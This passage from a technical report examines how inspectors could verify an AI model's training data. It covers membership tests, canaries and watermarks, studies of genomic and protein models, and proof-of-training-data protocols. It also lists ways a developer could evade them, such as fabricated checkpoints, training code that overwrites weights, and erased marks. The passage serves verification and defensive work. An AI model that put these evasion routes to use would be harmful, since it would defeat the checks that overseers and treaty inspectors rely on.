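Morris and colleagues then fitted a formula that predicts how well a plain-loss test identifies members. They measure success with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and the share of flagged texts that are members. On their scale, 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. With r for the size of the dataset divided by the model's capacity, the law is

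$$F_1 = \frac{1}{2}\Big(1 + 1.34\,\sigma\big(-0.034\,(r - 33.14)\big)\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The formula above uses the ratio of dataset size to capacity, which gives the limits that the paper describes, close to 1 for tiny datasets and 0.5 for enormous ones. The paper prints the inverse ratio, capacity over dataset size, which would predict near-perfect success on an infinite dataset.

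To validate the law, the researchers chose dataset sizes for which it predicted scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55, and trained two larger models on each. The sizes appear to be measured in passages of 64 tokens.

| Weights | Passages (millions) | Predicted F1 | Observed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 124 million | 6.1 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 124 million | 13.6 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 1.56 billion | 18.9 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
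| 1.56 billion | 76.8 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 1.56 billion | 170.7 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

About half of the law's predictions are within 1.5 points of the observed scores, although Morris and colleagues describe them as generally that close. The worst is off by 9 points. The law is therefore good at separating easy cases from hopeless ones but unreliable for those in between.

Working backwards from these sizes, r is about 15.3 times the number of training tokens per weight. That makes the law easy to apply to a model with 100 million weights, which can store about 360 million bits:

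- If the developer trains it on 64 million tokens, or 1 million passages, it can store at most 360 bits per passage. Here r is 9.8 and the predicted F1 is 0.96.
- If he trains it on 2 billion tokens, or 31 million passages, it can store at most 11.5 bits per passage. Here r is 306 and the predicted F1 is 0.50.

The second case follows the common rule of 20 tokens per weight, so the law predicts that plain loss fails on any model trained that way. The law doesn't rule out stronger tests, and LiRA reached AUCs of up to 0.7 on such models, even after a single pass over the data.

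Training on each text only a few times is a reason to expect less than the law predicts. In the capacity experiments, the models trained for a million steps on batches of 2,048 sequences, so they saw each sequence in a 4-million-sequence dataset about 500 times. Even that much training did not bring the models to capacity on the two largest datasets. A model trained on each web page once will retain far less of it.

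#### Mixed data

The law uses a single number for the size of the dataset. This works for Morris and colleagues because all their text came from one collection of web pages, without duplicates, cut into passages of equal length. A corpus of DNA with some English in it is less uniform, so a single number may not describe it well.

The hypothetical DNA model has 7 billion weights, so its capacity is about 25 billion bits. Its 3 billion characters of undeclared English come to about 5 billion bits if a model without specific memories needs 1.7 bits per character. The model could in principle store all of the English, but the DNA, at up to 2 bits per letter, comes to nearly 600 billion bits. If English and DNA shared the capacity in proportion to their size in bits, each web page would get at most about 110 bits, compared with about 2,700 if the model stored the English completely. The law can't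 be used to choose between these figures.

Some evidence suggests that models memorise unusual text more than typical text. Morris and colleagues trained a model with 20 million weights on web text that was almost all English. Of the twenty passages it memorised best, 17 contained text in another language, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from its first token. A model trained mostly on DNA sequences may likewise memorise an English sentence more than a typical sequence. But the passages in other languages were rare, so the model had little chance to learn Japanese in general. A model trained on two million English pages would learn English in general, and so would rely less on memorising any single page.

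### Small vocabularies

The law was fitted to text in ordinary tokens, while a DNA model may have a vocabulary of four letters. Kharitonov, Baroni and Hupkes (2021), in *How BPE Affects Memorization in Transformers*, found that vocabulary size affects memorisation. They trained three types of model on the same English sentence pairs, with vocabularies of 611 to 18,336 tokens. In all three, a membership test based on loss alone did better with every increase in vocabulary. When one type was trained on random labels, which it could only memorise, it got 87% right with the smallest vocabulary and over 98% with the largest.

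A larger vocabulary also adds weights, but its effect on memorisation persisted when Kharitonov and colleagues kept the number of weights roughly constant. The effect also appeared on random strings, so better compression of repetitive text can't explain it. When they added duplicate tokens, which enlarge the vocabulary without shortening the text, they saw a different pattern. They conjecture that a larger vocabulary aids memorisation mainly because it encodes the same sentence in fewer tokens, and shorter sequences are easier to memorise.

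If so, English disguised as DNA should be unusually hard to detect with membership tests, because it takes about sixteen times as many tokens as ordinary English. This is an extrapolation, though, since a four-letter vocabulary is far smaller than any in the study, and the models went over their data many times.

### Canaries in genomic models

The most detailed study of a narrow domain is *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (Nemecek, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers were concerned that a model trained on patients' genomes might reveal them. They trained four models on DNA containing *canaries*, random strings inserted to check whether a model has memorised them.

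The researchers built the smallest model, SimpleDNALM, for the study and trained it from scratch. The other three were published DNA models that they trained further. For Evo, the largest, they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

Each training set had 1,000 sequences of 256 letters. The four sources were random letters, the bacterium *E. coli*, yeast, and a benchmark of promoters, which are stretches of DNA that help switch genes on. The researchers added 100 canaries of 64 letters to each set. They inserted 25 of these once, 25 five times, 25 ten times and 25 twenty times. They repeated every experiment with three random seeds.

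They then ran a membership test on the ordinary sequences and tried to recover the canaries. For recovery, they gave the model the beginning of a canary and searched for the most probable continuations. The ranges below cover the four sources:

| Model | Weights | Membership AUC | Canaries recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleDNALM | 12.9 million | 0.72–0.76 | 45–51% |
| HyenaDNA | 14.2 million | 0.73–0.74 | 15–23% |
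| DNABERT-2 | 117 million | 0.71–0.74 | 9–17% |
| Evo | 7 billion | 0.70–0.79 | 67% on random DNA, 100% on the rest |

For SimpleDNALM, recovery rose sharply with repetition, from 8–12% for canaries inserted once to 88–100% for those inserted twenty times. Recovery from HyenaDNA rose less, to 18–40% at twenty copies, and recovery from DNABERT-2 stayed at about 12–15% regardless of the number of copies. On real genomes, recovery from Evo was 100%, even for canaries that appeared in only one place in the training set.

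Nemecek and colleagues conclude that the effect of repetition known from language models also occurs in DNA models, and that the type of model matters more than the source of the DNA. They suggest that DNABERT-2 resists recovery because it is a masked model, but note that it also differs from the other models in size and vocabulary.

#### Doubts about the numbers

The study reports no results for canaries that the researchers generated but never inserted, so it is unclear how often the recovery procedure succeeds by chance. This matters most for DNABERT-2, whose recovery rate was the same whether a canary was inserted once or twenty times, as would be expected if the recoveries were due to chance. HyenaDNA's recovery rate on random DNA fell from 74% for canaries of 32 letters to 20% for canaries of 128. Nemecek and colleagues suggest that short canaries leave few enough possibilities to search,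 which is another reason to measure the rate of chance recovery.

In one of Evo's three runs on random DNA, the model predicted the canaries no better than fresh sequences, so it had apparently learned nothing about them. This failed run serves as an accidental control. The procedure still recovered 5 of the 100 canaries. More worryingly, the membership test had an AUC of 0.75, about the same as in the successful runs.

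The membership AUCs are therefore hard to take at face value. In other results, they also bear little relation to how much the models had learned. DNABERT-2 predicted its yeast training sequences far better than fresh ones, while SimpleDNALM predicted both about equally well, yet their AUCs were 0.73 and 0.75. The method may be part of the reason. Nemecek and colleagues call it a likelihood ratio attack, but it fits one curve to the losses of the known training sequences and another to those of the test sequences. An inspector would not know which texts to use for each curve.

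The canary results have problems too. *Perplexity* expresses loss as a number of equally likely choices, so guessing among four letters gives a perplexity of 4. SimpleDNALM's average perplexity on the canaries was between 3.83 and 3.93, barely better than guessing. If it could reproduce about half of them, its perplexity on those should be close to 1 and the average about 2.5, unless the part it had to recover was only a few letters long.

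In the appendix, Nemecek and colleagues tested whether someone could pick out the canaries by simple features, including length. They say this check used the same data pipeline as the main experiments. Canaries had 64 letters and ordinary sequences had 256, so length should separate them perfectly, but the reported AUC for length is 0.51, which adds to the doubt. Mislabelled sequences would explain both this result and why, in most of the experiments, the models' perplexity on the canaries is almost the same as on the ordinary training sequences.

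The most trustworthy finding is SimpleDNALM's rise with repetition, because luck should affect canaries equally whether they appear once or twenty times. It still needs replication.

#### Small datasets and further training

The study's design also limits what an inspector can conclude from it. Nearly half of the items in the training set were canaries (900 copies, alongside 1,000 ordinary sequences), while undeclared text could make up a much smaller share. Full-scale models are also trained on billions of letters, while these were trained on about 300,000. By Morris and colleagues' estimate, even SimpleDNALM could store that dataset more than seventy times over.

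The model used hardly any of that capacity. On random DNA, its perplexity was 3.93 on the training sequences and 4.00 on new ones, a difference of about 0.025 memorised bits per letter. How much a model memorises, within the limit set by its capacity, depends on the training recipe. Nemecek and colleagues stopped training once the loss on the test sequences no longer improved, which tends to limit memorisation.

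Three of the four models had also been trained on DNA before the experiment. The study shows how well a model retains the last and smallest part of its training data. This matches the case where a developer adds a little text at the end of training, rather than training on text first.

### Sequences recovered from Evo 2

*Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did test original training, using the published 7-billion-weight version of Evo 2, a successor to Evo, with its weights unchanged. The model's training corpus is public and contains 8.8 trillion letters, over 1,200 for every weight. For a dataset of that size, the law of Morris and colleagues predicts that plain loss cannot identify members.

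The method needs only the model's output:

1. The researchers gave the model the first 300 or 500 letters of a passage from a virus that infects bacteria, or from a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA.
2. They sampled up to 30 continuations of 5,000 letters each.
3. They looked for groups of at least eight continuations that nearly agreed with each other, with at least 99% identical letters over at least 70% of their length.
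4. They compared the sequences in each group with a part of the training data that they had not used for prompts.

The test is based on the idea that a model rarely writes the same long passage eight times unless it has memorised it. In 304 runs with 300 prompts each, the study found 888 groups of repeated passages. Of these, 85 contained a match of at least 500 letters with a training sequence. Removing repetitive sequences and those that matched more than one record left 22. The longest matches in the study covered all 5,000 letters.

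Similarity between related viruses explains many of these matches. The prompts also came from training sequences, and related viruses share long stretches of nearly identical DNA, so a model that continues a prompt's source sequence will also match that sequence's relatives. Mao and colleagues therefore checked each match against the records that supplied the prompts. Only 11 of the 22 matches remained when they excluded those with a relative at least 99% identical, and only four remained when they lowered the limit to 98%. Those four cover two places in the training data, one in a virus and one in a plasmid.

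The control does not cover relatives elsewhere in the training corpus, and the study made no comparison with DNA that Evo 2 had never seen. The study is good evidence that a genome model can reproduce long stretches of natural DNA, but weaker evidence that the model memorised a particular record.

Low loss was a poor sign of memorised text in these experiments. In a separate test with greedy decoding, the researchers picked the continuation with the lowest loss from each of 27 runs. None matched the training data, and 26 were too repetitive to count. An inspector who searches a DNA model's output for memorised text should filter out repeats before ranking the rest. Looking for agreement between samples might help her find undeclared text without already knowing what it is, but she would still need prompts that make the model produce it.

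### Proteins, molecules, forecasts and code

Both genomic studies test whether DNA sequences were in a DNA model's training data. The inspector already has the declared DNA and wants to detect undeclared text, which no published experiment on a narrow model seems to have tested for. Studies from other fields have the same limitation, and some kinds of model have no membership studies.

#### Proteins

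Nobody appears to have published a membership test on a protein language model. One obstacle is finding non-members. *Evaluating out of distribution generalization of protein language models* explains that developers train these models on such a broad sample of known proteins that test sequences unrelated to the training data are hard to find. The study avoids this problem by training its own models on data divided so that no protein in one part has a detectable relative in another. Such a division would also suit a membership experiment.

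An earlier paper, *Two sequence- and two structure-based ML models have learned different aspects*, reports that some recent protein models predicted amino acids with about 95% accuracy. Given this accuracy, the researchers were fairly sure that the models had trained on the test proteins, and they switched to older versions mainly for this reason. However, high accuracy could not show which proteins a model had seen.

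A narrow model can have a large training set. The same paper reports that ESM-1b, which has 650 million weights, was trained on about 27 million protein sequences. At roughly 300 amino acids per protein, that is about 12 amino acids per weight in each pass over the data. If Morris and colleagues' law applied to proteins, it would predict an F1 of about 0.50.

The most relevant protein study for judging what kind of text a model was trained on is *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026). It finds that ESM models, as measured by perplexity, predict cellular proteins well, viral proteins less well, and shuffled and random sequences worst. A model trained only on its declared protein data should predict English written in amino-acid letters nearly as poorly as random sequences. If a suspect model predicted the English as well as it predicts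 viral proteins, the inspector would have a good reason to investigate.

#### Molecules and forecasts

In chemistry, *Publishing Neural Networks in Drug Discovery Might Compromise Training Data Privacy* (2024) runs two membership attacks on networks that predict properties of molecules, such as whether a molecule is active. It compares several ways of representing a molecule and repeats each experiment 20 times. There seems to be no similar study of chemical language models, which generate sequences instead of predicting properties.

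*Membership Inference Attacks Against Time-Series Models* (2024) tests six forecasting models on two medical datasets. It adds two features to the usual scores, based on how well the model predicts a series' trend and seasonal pattern, because a model should predict both more accurately for series it trained on. *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) tests for whole users as well as single records, which resembles the step from membership inference to dataset inference. Large general-purpose forecasting models seem to be untested.

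These models take numbers as input, as weather models do. A developer could still turn the bytes of a text into a series of numbers, but the inspector would have to guess which conversion they used, as she would with DNA.

#### Code

Researchers have studied code models far more. *Are AI Coders Snitches?* (2025) lists several methods designed for code. One trains reference models, then trains a classifier on their completions. Another learns from how the model's output changes when prompts are altered. The study compares both with general scores based on token probabilities, using functions in several programming languages. It also tests *code clones*, which are copies with changes such as new variable names. Clones make membership in the training data hard to define, since a copy with renamed variables is a different text but the same program. *Analyzing Code Provenance in LLMs for Programming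 Education* (2026) uses membership tests to estimate whether a model was trained on a given coursework assignment.

A code model's declared data contains plenty of English in comments and documentation, so these methods address only part of the inspector's problem with such a model. They may help her more with a DNA model if she suspects that its developer added code. However, code was no easier to detect than web pages in the matched experiments on OLMo 2.

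### What reference models cost

The strongest single-text tests need reference models, which take much less compute to train when the model being tested is small and narrow. At 6 FLOP per weight per token and 20 tokens per weight, training a model with P weights takes 6 × P × 20P = 120P² FLOP, so a model with ten times as many weights takes a hundred times as much compute.

One training run of a model with 100 million weights takes 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP. The table compares training four reference models with training the 128 that Hayes and colleagues used. The last row is for the hypothetical DNA model, which is trained on 300 billion letters, about 43 per weight. The times assume 16 H100 chips running at the speed that Scher and colleagues calculate for them.

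| Weights | One run (FLOP) | 128 runs (FLOP) | Time for 4 runs | Time for 128 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1.5 × 10^20 | 5 minutes | 3 hours |
| 1 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 1.5 × 10^22 | 8 hours | 11 days |
| 7 billion (DNA) | 1.3 × 10^22 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 5 weeks | 3 years |

Small models use chips less efficiently, so the first row underestimates the time needed. Even if the full test took ten times as long, an inspector could run it on a model with 100 million weights in little more than a day. For the DNA model, the 128 runs together would take more compute than the draft agreement allows for any single training run.

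The inspector loses little accuracy by using fewer reference models. For Hayes and colleagues' 140-million-weight model, training 64 reference models instead of four took sixteen times as much compute but raised the best AUC only from 0.643 to 0.678. If she suspects that a whole collection was used, she can compensate by testing more texts. The formula for pooled scores gives about 61 texts per side for an AUC of 0.678 and about 97 for an AUC of 0.643, provided that the texts are independent.

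Rossi and colleagues claim that their version of the test, which models the correlations between a text's tokens, makes strong audits possible with only a few reference models. If that holds for narrow models, it would help most in the last row of the table, where each avoided run saves the inspector about nine days.

The test for a kind of text needs even less precision, so four replicas could be enough. For a model with 1 billion weights, these would take the inspector a working day.

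## Planted text and training records

An inspector can afford to retrain a small declared narrow model a few times and see how an honest copy behaves. Nobody outside the company can do this for a large commercial model, and Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary membership tests therefore can't prove anything about such models. Their argument has four premises:

1. A test proves that a developer trained on a text only if it would rarely accuse a developer who did not.
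2. This false positive rate concerns one text and many models. It is the share of models trained without the text that would still trigger the test.
3. To measure the rate, the tester must know the rest of the training data and train new models on it. For a large commercial model, she can do neither.
4. Other texts that the model has not seen cannot stand in for the missing models.

In symbols, let x be the suspect text, D the rest of the training data, T the membership score, and S the range of scores that the tester counts as evidence. Then

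$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D)}\big[T(f,x)\in S\big].$$

The false-alarm rate for a text x is the share of models f trained without x that the test flags. A tester who scores other unseen texts on a single model measures a different rate, and the two can differ widely. Suppose half of all models trained without a certain article have a loss of 0 on it, the other half have a loss of 1, and every other unseen text always has a loss of 1. A tester who flags losses below 0.5 will get no false alarms on the other texts, but she will wrongly accuse half of the developers who didn't train on the article. Real models vary less than this, but Hayes and colleagues found that the same article could look like training data for one model and not for another.

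Suitable unseen texts are also hard to find. Articles written after training differ from the suspect articles in date and topic. Comparing articles from just before and just after the end of data collection reduces the difference, but the developer may have copied the website a year earlier. In that case, none of the suspect articles were in the training data, and the test misses the older articles that were.

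Another problem with using unpublished drafts as a held-out set for dataset inference is that a model can find the published version more likely without having trained on it. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random, so that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still find the published version more likely than the draft, because so many people have written about Harry Potter.

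### Exceptions and replies

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof. One is extracting a long, unusual text from the model, because so many other continuations were possible. The other two are random strings and watermarks, which the owner adds to the text before publishing it. The tester can then calculate the false positive rate without training any models. Zhang and colleagues also accept membership tests in experiments where the researcher controls the data and can retrain, and as a filter if a more reliable method then checks whatever the test flags. An inspector could use membership scores as a filter to decide which parts of a training run to examine.

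Retraining removes the third premise, because each replica trained on the declared data only is a random draw of f from the formula above.

The Harry Potter objection also no longer applies, because a model that learned about Harry Potter from fan sites has still trained on undeclared English. The same reply answers an earlier objection in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022). Rezaei and Liu found that membership tests often flag non-members that closely resemble a member, and showed how an accused company could use this to discredit an auditor in court.

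A very low false positive rate still requires many replicas, so for larger models the inspector needs a method that does not depend on retraining.

### One string out of a thousand

A *canary test* gets its false positive rate from a random draw. Suppose the owner of a news site wants to know which developers train on her articles:

1. She generates 1,000 random strings in the same format, such as "k7Qz-40Lm".
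2. She draws one at random and adds it to her pages, perhaps in hidden code that a web crawler collects but readers do not see. She never publishes the other 999.
3. When a developer releases a model, she measures its loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest to highest.
4. The p-value is the rank of the planted string divided by 1,000.

If the planted string has the third-lowest loss among the 1,000 candidates, the p-value is 0.003. A model that never saw the string ranks the candidates in some order, and the owner was equally likely to have drawn any of them. The chance that she drew one of the top three is therefore exactly 3 in 1,000, whatever data the developer used. In general, if she accuses the developer only when the planted string ranks among the top k of N candidates, the false positive rate is at most k/N.

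This holds only if the draw was random and had no other influence on the training data. A meaningless hidden string meets the second condition because nobody will quote or discuss it. The owner should deposit the list and the result of the draw with a third party beforehand, so nobody can accuse her of picking the "planted" string afterwards.

With 1,000 candidate strings, the p-value can't be lower than 0.001. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a random nine-digit number to each article, which gives a billion candidates. The tester can estimate the added number's rank from a random sample of the candidates.

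The owner can also combine weak results from several canaries. Suppose she plants 20, each drawn from its own list, and 18 of them rank in the better half of their lists. If the model saw none of them, the chance of at least 18 ranking that well is 211 in 1,048,576, or about 0.0002, even if no single rank is remarkable.

Another advantage of the canary test is that guessing the wrong encoding does not raise an inspector's risk of accusing an honest developer. If a developer has disguised English as DNA and she guesses the wrong encoding, the losses on the strings are meaningless and she may miss the text, but the planted string is still no more likely than any other to rank near the top. If she tries several encodings, she has to correct for the number of attempts.

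### How many copies a model needs

Randomisation controls false alarms, but the test works only if the model has memorised the string. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) measured how much repetition this takes. The researchers planted sequences called traps, named after the fictitious streets that mapmakers add to catch copyists, in 7,500 public-domain books. A partner team trained a 1.3-billion-weight model on 3 trillion tokens that included these books. The training run used each book twice.

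Short and medium-length traps that occurred 100 times in a book were undetectable. For traps of 100 tokens that occurred 1,000 times, the best membership score had an AUC of 0.748. Traps with surprising wording were easier to detect, with an AUC of about 0.8, compared with 0.65 for predictable wording.

Even with an AUC of 0.748, a canary test is weak. On average, a single planted trap would score lower than about a quarter of the unplanted ones and rank about 253rd among 1,000 candidates, for a p-value of 0.25. If the scores of planted and unplanted traps follow bell curves of equal width, a publisher would need about 15 such traps in different books for a 90% chance of detection at a 1% false positive rate.

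In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) use the ranking test. They appended one random string to many documents and trained models for a single pass over 100 million tokens. Marking more documents made the string easier to detect, but marking more than about 200 helped little. Longer strings continued to help, because an average over more characters varies less among the unplanted strings. The mark became harder to detect as the dataset grew, unless the model grew too.

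They also tested BLOOM, a public model with 176 billion weights, using marks already in its training data. These were SHA hashes that users had posted on Stack Exchange. A SHA hash is a random-looking string that a program computes from a file. The test reliably detected hashes that occurred more than 90 times.

A second design by Wei and colleagues replaces letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets. Readers don't notice, but the model receives different tokens. Choosing the replacements separately for each word gave a mark about as strong as a random string of 20 characters. However, the marks of different publishers weakened each other, which did not happen with random strings. A developer can also easily erase such marks by converting the lookalikes back to ordinary letters.

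It is hard to say how many copies the hypothetical DNA model would need. It trained on about 43 letters per weight, compared with roughly 2,300 tokens per weight for the model with the traps, so it had more capacity to memorise each string. But if the developer trained it on the DNA last, that training may have overwritten much of what it had memorised.

### The order of a benchmark

Some published data contains randomness that nobody added for detection. *Proving Test Set Contamination* uses the order of the examples in a benchmark. If the creators could have listed 1,000 questions in any order, a model that never saw the file should not tend to assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. A model trained on the file may do so because it learned which question follows which.

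In its simplest form, the test compares the probability the model assigns to the file in its published order with the probabilities it assigns to, say, 999 random shuffles of the file. If the published order is more probable than every shuffle, the p-value is 1/1,000. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) reports that the test works on models with as few as 1.4 billion weights, on files of only 1,000 examples, and when the file appeared only a few times in the training data. The paper found little evidence of widespread contamination in four public models.

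The p-value is valid only if the published order is arbitrary. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a comparison of language models across many languages, applied the test to models with 7 billion weights at a significance level of 0.001. It reported contamination in every model except the base version of Gemma. One of the affected benchmarks was XQuAD, which has several questions about each passage. If the file keeps those questions together, the published order is easier to predict than a shuffled one, even for a model that was never trained on the file.

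The ordering test could be useful to an inspector because it works on existing files and needs no planted mark. She can check for false alarms with a control model, as in dataset inference. But a developer can defeat the test by shuffling the questions before training.

### Watermarked model outputs

A developer may also train on text that another company's chatbot wrote. Some chatbots can *watermark* their output. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the chatbot chooses green ones slightly more often than it otherwise would. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a passage contains 28 green tokens. It would contain about 9 if a person had written it, and the probability of getting 28 by chance is 7 × 10^-14.

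A model trained on such text picks up part of the preference for green tokens. The tester collects text from the suspect model and counts the green tokens. Since the key is random, she can calculate how many to expect from a model that never saw watermarked text. Zhang and colleagues report that the trace is detectable with high confidence when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked.

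In the hypothetical DNA model, English makes up only 1% of the training data. The share of the English that is watermarked may matter more than the share of all the training data that is watermarked, but no experiment has tested this. The inspector would also need the watermark key, so the chatbot's owner would have to cooperate.

### Filters, duplicates and unmarked text

Repetition makes a mark detectable, but developers routinely delete repeated text. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes "fuzzy" traps, whose copies differ slightly so that a search for exact duplicates misses them. According to the paper, current quality filters probably won't remove these traps, because the sequences resemble human writing, but it leaves the full range of filters for future work. It also acknowledges that an informed and motivated developer could remove them. Surprising wording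 makes a trap easier to detect in the model but also more likely to fail a filter that discards improbable text.

Other designs are meant to hide the mark in ordinary prose. *LexiMark* (2025) replaces selected words with less predictable synonyms and reports higher AUCs than earlier methods on models further trained on the marked text. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) plants invented facts and later asks the model about them. It reports that these marks survive filtering better than earlier ones. A DNA model could not answer such questions, but an inspector could compare its loss on the planted fact with its loss on alternatives the owner was equally likely to have drawn.

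*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes canaries but leaves tests on real language models for future work. Its 36,000 trials were simulations based on success rates from earlier studies, so its reported AUC of 0.892 and its claim that the canaries still work after complete paraphrasing are not evidence that they work.

A more basic limit of all planted marks is that the owner has to add them before the developer collects the text, so an inspector can't mark web pages that a developer has already downloaded. An international agreement could call for encyclopedias and web archives to plant canaries from now on. The public trust proposed in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* could plant them easily, because it would supply the training data.

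The marks would have to be common enough to survive sampling. If a developer picks one page in a thousand from an archive of 2 billion pages, the archive must put the same string on 90,000 pages for him to collect about 90 copies. Those pages are only 0.0045% of the archive, but repeating the string that often gives him many chances to notice it. He can also avoid the marks by using text he collected before the archive added them.

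### Proof-of-Training-Data

Planted marks need the cooperation of whoever publishes the text. Choi and colleagues instead ask the developer for a *training transcript*, which consists of the data in the order of use, the code and settings, and regular checkpoints. The verifier then makes four checks:

1. She computes a random seed from the dataset and confirms that it produces the reported starting weights and data order. Changing a single character of the data changes both.
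2. She divides the run into segments, each ending in a checkpoint, and tests whether the model briefly overfitted to each segment's data at the right time.
3. She looks for segments in which the weights changed by an unusual amount.
4. She retrains the suspicious segments and some random ones, then compares the results with the reported checkpoints.

The second check relies on a short-lived drop in loss. Choi and colleagues define the memorisation of a text d at checkpoint W as the average loss on held-out texts minus the loss on d:

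$$\mathcal{M}(d,W)=\overline{L}_{\text{held-out}}(W)-L(d,W).$$

Suppose the average held-out loss stays at 3.2 bits. The texts that the developer assigned to segment 7 have a loss of 3.2 bits at the end of segment 6, 3.1 at the end of segment 7 and 3.15 at the end of segment 8. Their memorisation rises from 0 to 0.1 during segment 7, as expected if the developer trained on them then.

Choi and colleagues found this pattern in a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments, and in published checkpoints of Pythia. It was clearer in larger models and weaker near the end of training. The verifier needs a sample of only about 1% of the texts, and each segment requires four such samples. Measuring the loss on a text takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so the check uses 4 × 1% × 1/3, or about 1.3%, of the compute of the original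 run. Retraining segments takes additional compute.

The same measurement gives an upper limit on how much declared data the developer skipped. The verifier sets a cutoff so that the 10% of held-out texts with the smallest jumps in memorisation fall below it. Skipped texts should behave like held-out ones, so if the developer skipped 40% of a segment, at least 4% of the segment should fall below the cutoff. If only 0.5% does, the developer skipped at most about 5%. A higher figure does not prove that the developer skipped anything, but the verifier can use it to choose which segments to retrain.

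The first check may be the most valuable to the inspector because it can catch a developer who trained the model on English before training it on DNA. The developer has to show a run that begins from random weights he did not choose. If he joins the start of an honest run to the end of a run that began with English, the weights jump where the two meet, and the later checkpoints show no memorisation of the earlier data. Choi and colleagues detected both signs in a simulated case. The developer could insert artificial checkpoints to smooth out the jump, but these failed the memorisation test.

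#### How much text could slip through

The memorisation test shows that the developer used the declared data, but not that he used nothing else. To simulate undeclared data, Choi and colleagues added data to a single segment of the GPT-2 run, either 50% more in web text or 5% more in computer code. The memorisation test showed no difference, but the weights moved unusually far in that segment, and retraining exposed the addition. On Pythia with 70 million weights, retraining also exposed an addition of 1/32 to one of 143 segments.

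Choi and colleagues tried no smaller additions than these, so their results don't show where detection begins to fail. Scaled to the DNA model's 300 billion letters, 5% of one segment out of 18 is about 830 million letters, and 1/32 of one segment out of 143 is about 66 million. They say their checks would miss a modest amount of data confined to a few segments, because the change in the weights may be too small to stand out and the verifier is unlikely to pick those segments at random. The developer could also skip some DNA to make the weight change look normal, though he might then exceed the limit on skipped data and be caught. Using a lower learning rate than he reported might also hide the added data, but they did not test this.

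If retraining a segment always exposes undeclared text in it, random checks catch the developer with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − s)^k, where s is the share of segments that contain such text and k is the number the inspector retrains:

| Segments with undeclared text | Segments to retrain for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

If the DNA model's training run has 1,000 segments, retraining 59 of them would take 16 H100 chips about 13 hours. This makes it easy to catch a developer who spreads undeclared English text evenly over the run. If the developer puts all the text into one segment, random checks will probably miss it. But the text, at 1% of the training data, would be ten times as large as that segment's DNA data and should cause an obvious jump in the weights.

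The inspector also has to read the training code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a developer could submit "training" code that overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data, so that retraining would reproduce the checkpoints perfectly. The protocol also does not cover reinforcement learning, where the data is not known in advance. Like the replicas, it does not expose English hidden in the declared files.

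### Successors

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula above in a system that verifies scientific training runs. At the end of each epoch, the trainer records a cryptographic fingerprint of the checkpoints in a public ledger. The segments that the verifier will retrain are drawn at random only after this, so the trainer cannot prepare them specially. The measured detection rates roughly matched the formula.

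The study also tested whether a verifier could check statistics from each training step, such as the size of the weight changes, instead of retraining. This check failed when the trainer fabricated a run by copying statistics from a genuine one. All the models had between 100,000 and 500,000 weights. Nguyen and colleagues tested wrong labels, altered training steps and fabricated runs, but not undeclared text.

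The tamper-evident record in *Training Witnesses* addresses a problem closer to the inspector's. The system stores fingerprints of the data, the weights and the optimiser's internal state at every training step. It also repeats a random 1% of the steps to check that the declared data produces the recorded change. In tests on a language model, it detected added data far more reliably than the protocol of Choi and colleagues. For a model with 2 billion weights, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

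Repeating 1% of the steps is unlikely to catch very small additions. If this is the only check that can expose an altered step, a developer who adds text in 300 steps has about a 5% chance of escaping detection (0.99^300), but one who adds it in only 10 steps has about a 90% chance. The practical version also relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own computers. Its designers assume that the developer can't forge or modify this program, which is a strong assumption if the developer is a government or a large company. They also describe a version that uses cryptographic proofs instead of the program, but similar proofs have been too slow for large training runs.

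Some cryptographic proofs would also let an auditor ask questions about data that stays secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, in which the developer proves that a committed dataset produced the model and later answers questions about the dataset, such as what share of it is English. If the proof also starts from verified random weights, it rules out training on any other data.

Under a treaty, the two sides may prefer to rerun parts of the training in a data centre that both trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says this could verify almost every property of a run, including its data. It also proposes that individual chips save occasional snapshots of the weights, which the inspector could compare with the transcript, and rates this as moderately feasible within one to five years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes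 a design in which a secure processor records hashes of the training data and counts the chip's operations. If the declared run accounts for every operation, the developer had no compute left on those chips to train on undeclared text, but could have used other chips.

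## What a negative result can and cannot show

Suppose the developer kept no training record that the inspector trusts. She tests the finished model, and none of her tests flags it. The developer may be honest, or he may have used undeclared text that the tests can't detect. The result should reassure her more if the tests have high power, meaning a high chance of flagging the model if he had cheated.

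### One result from three tests

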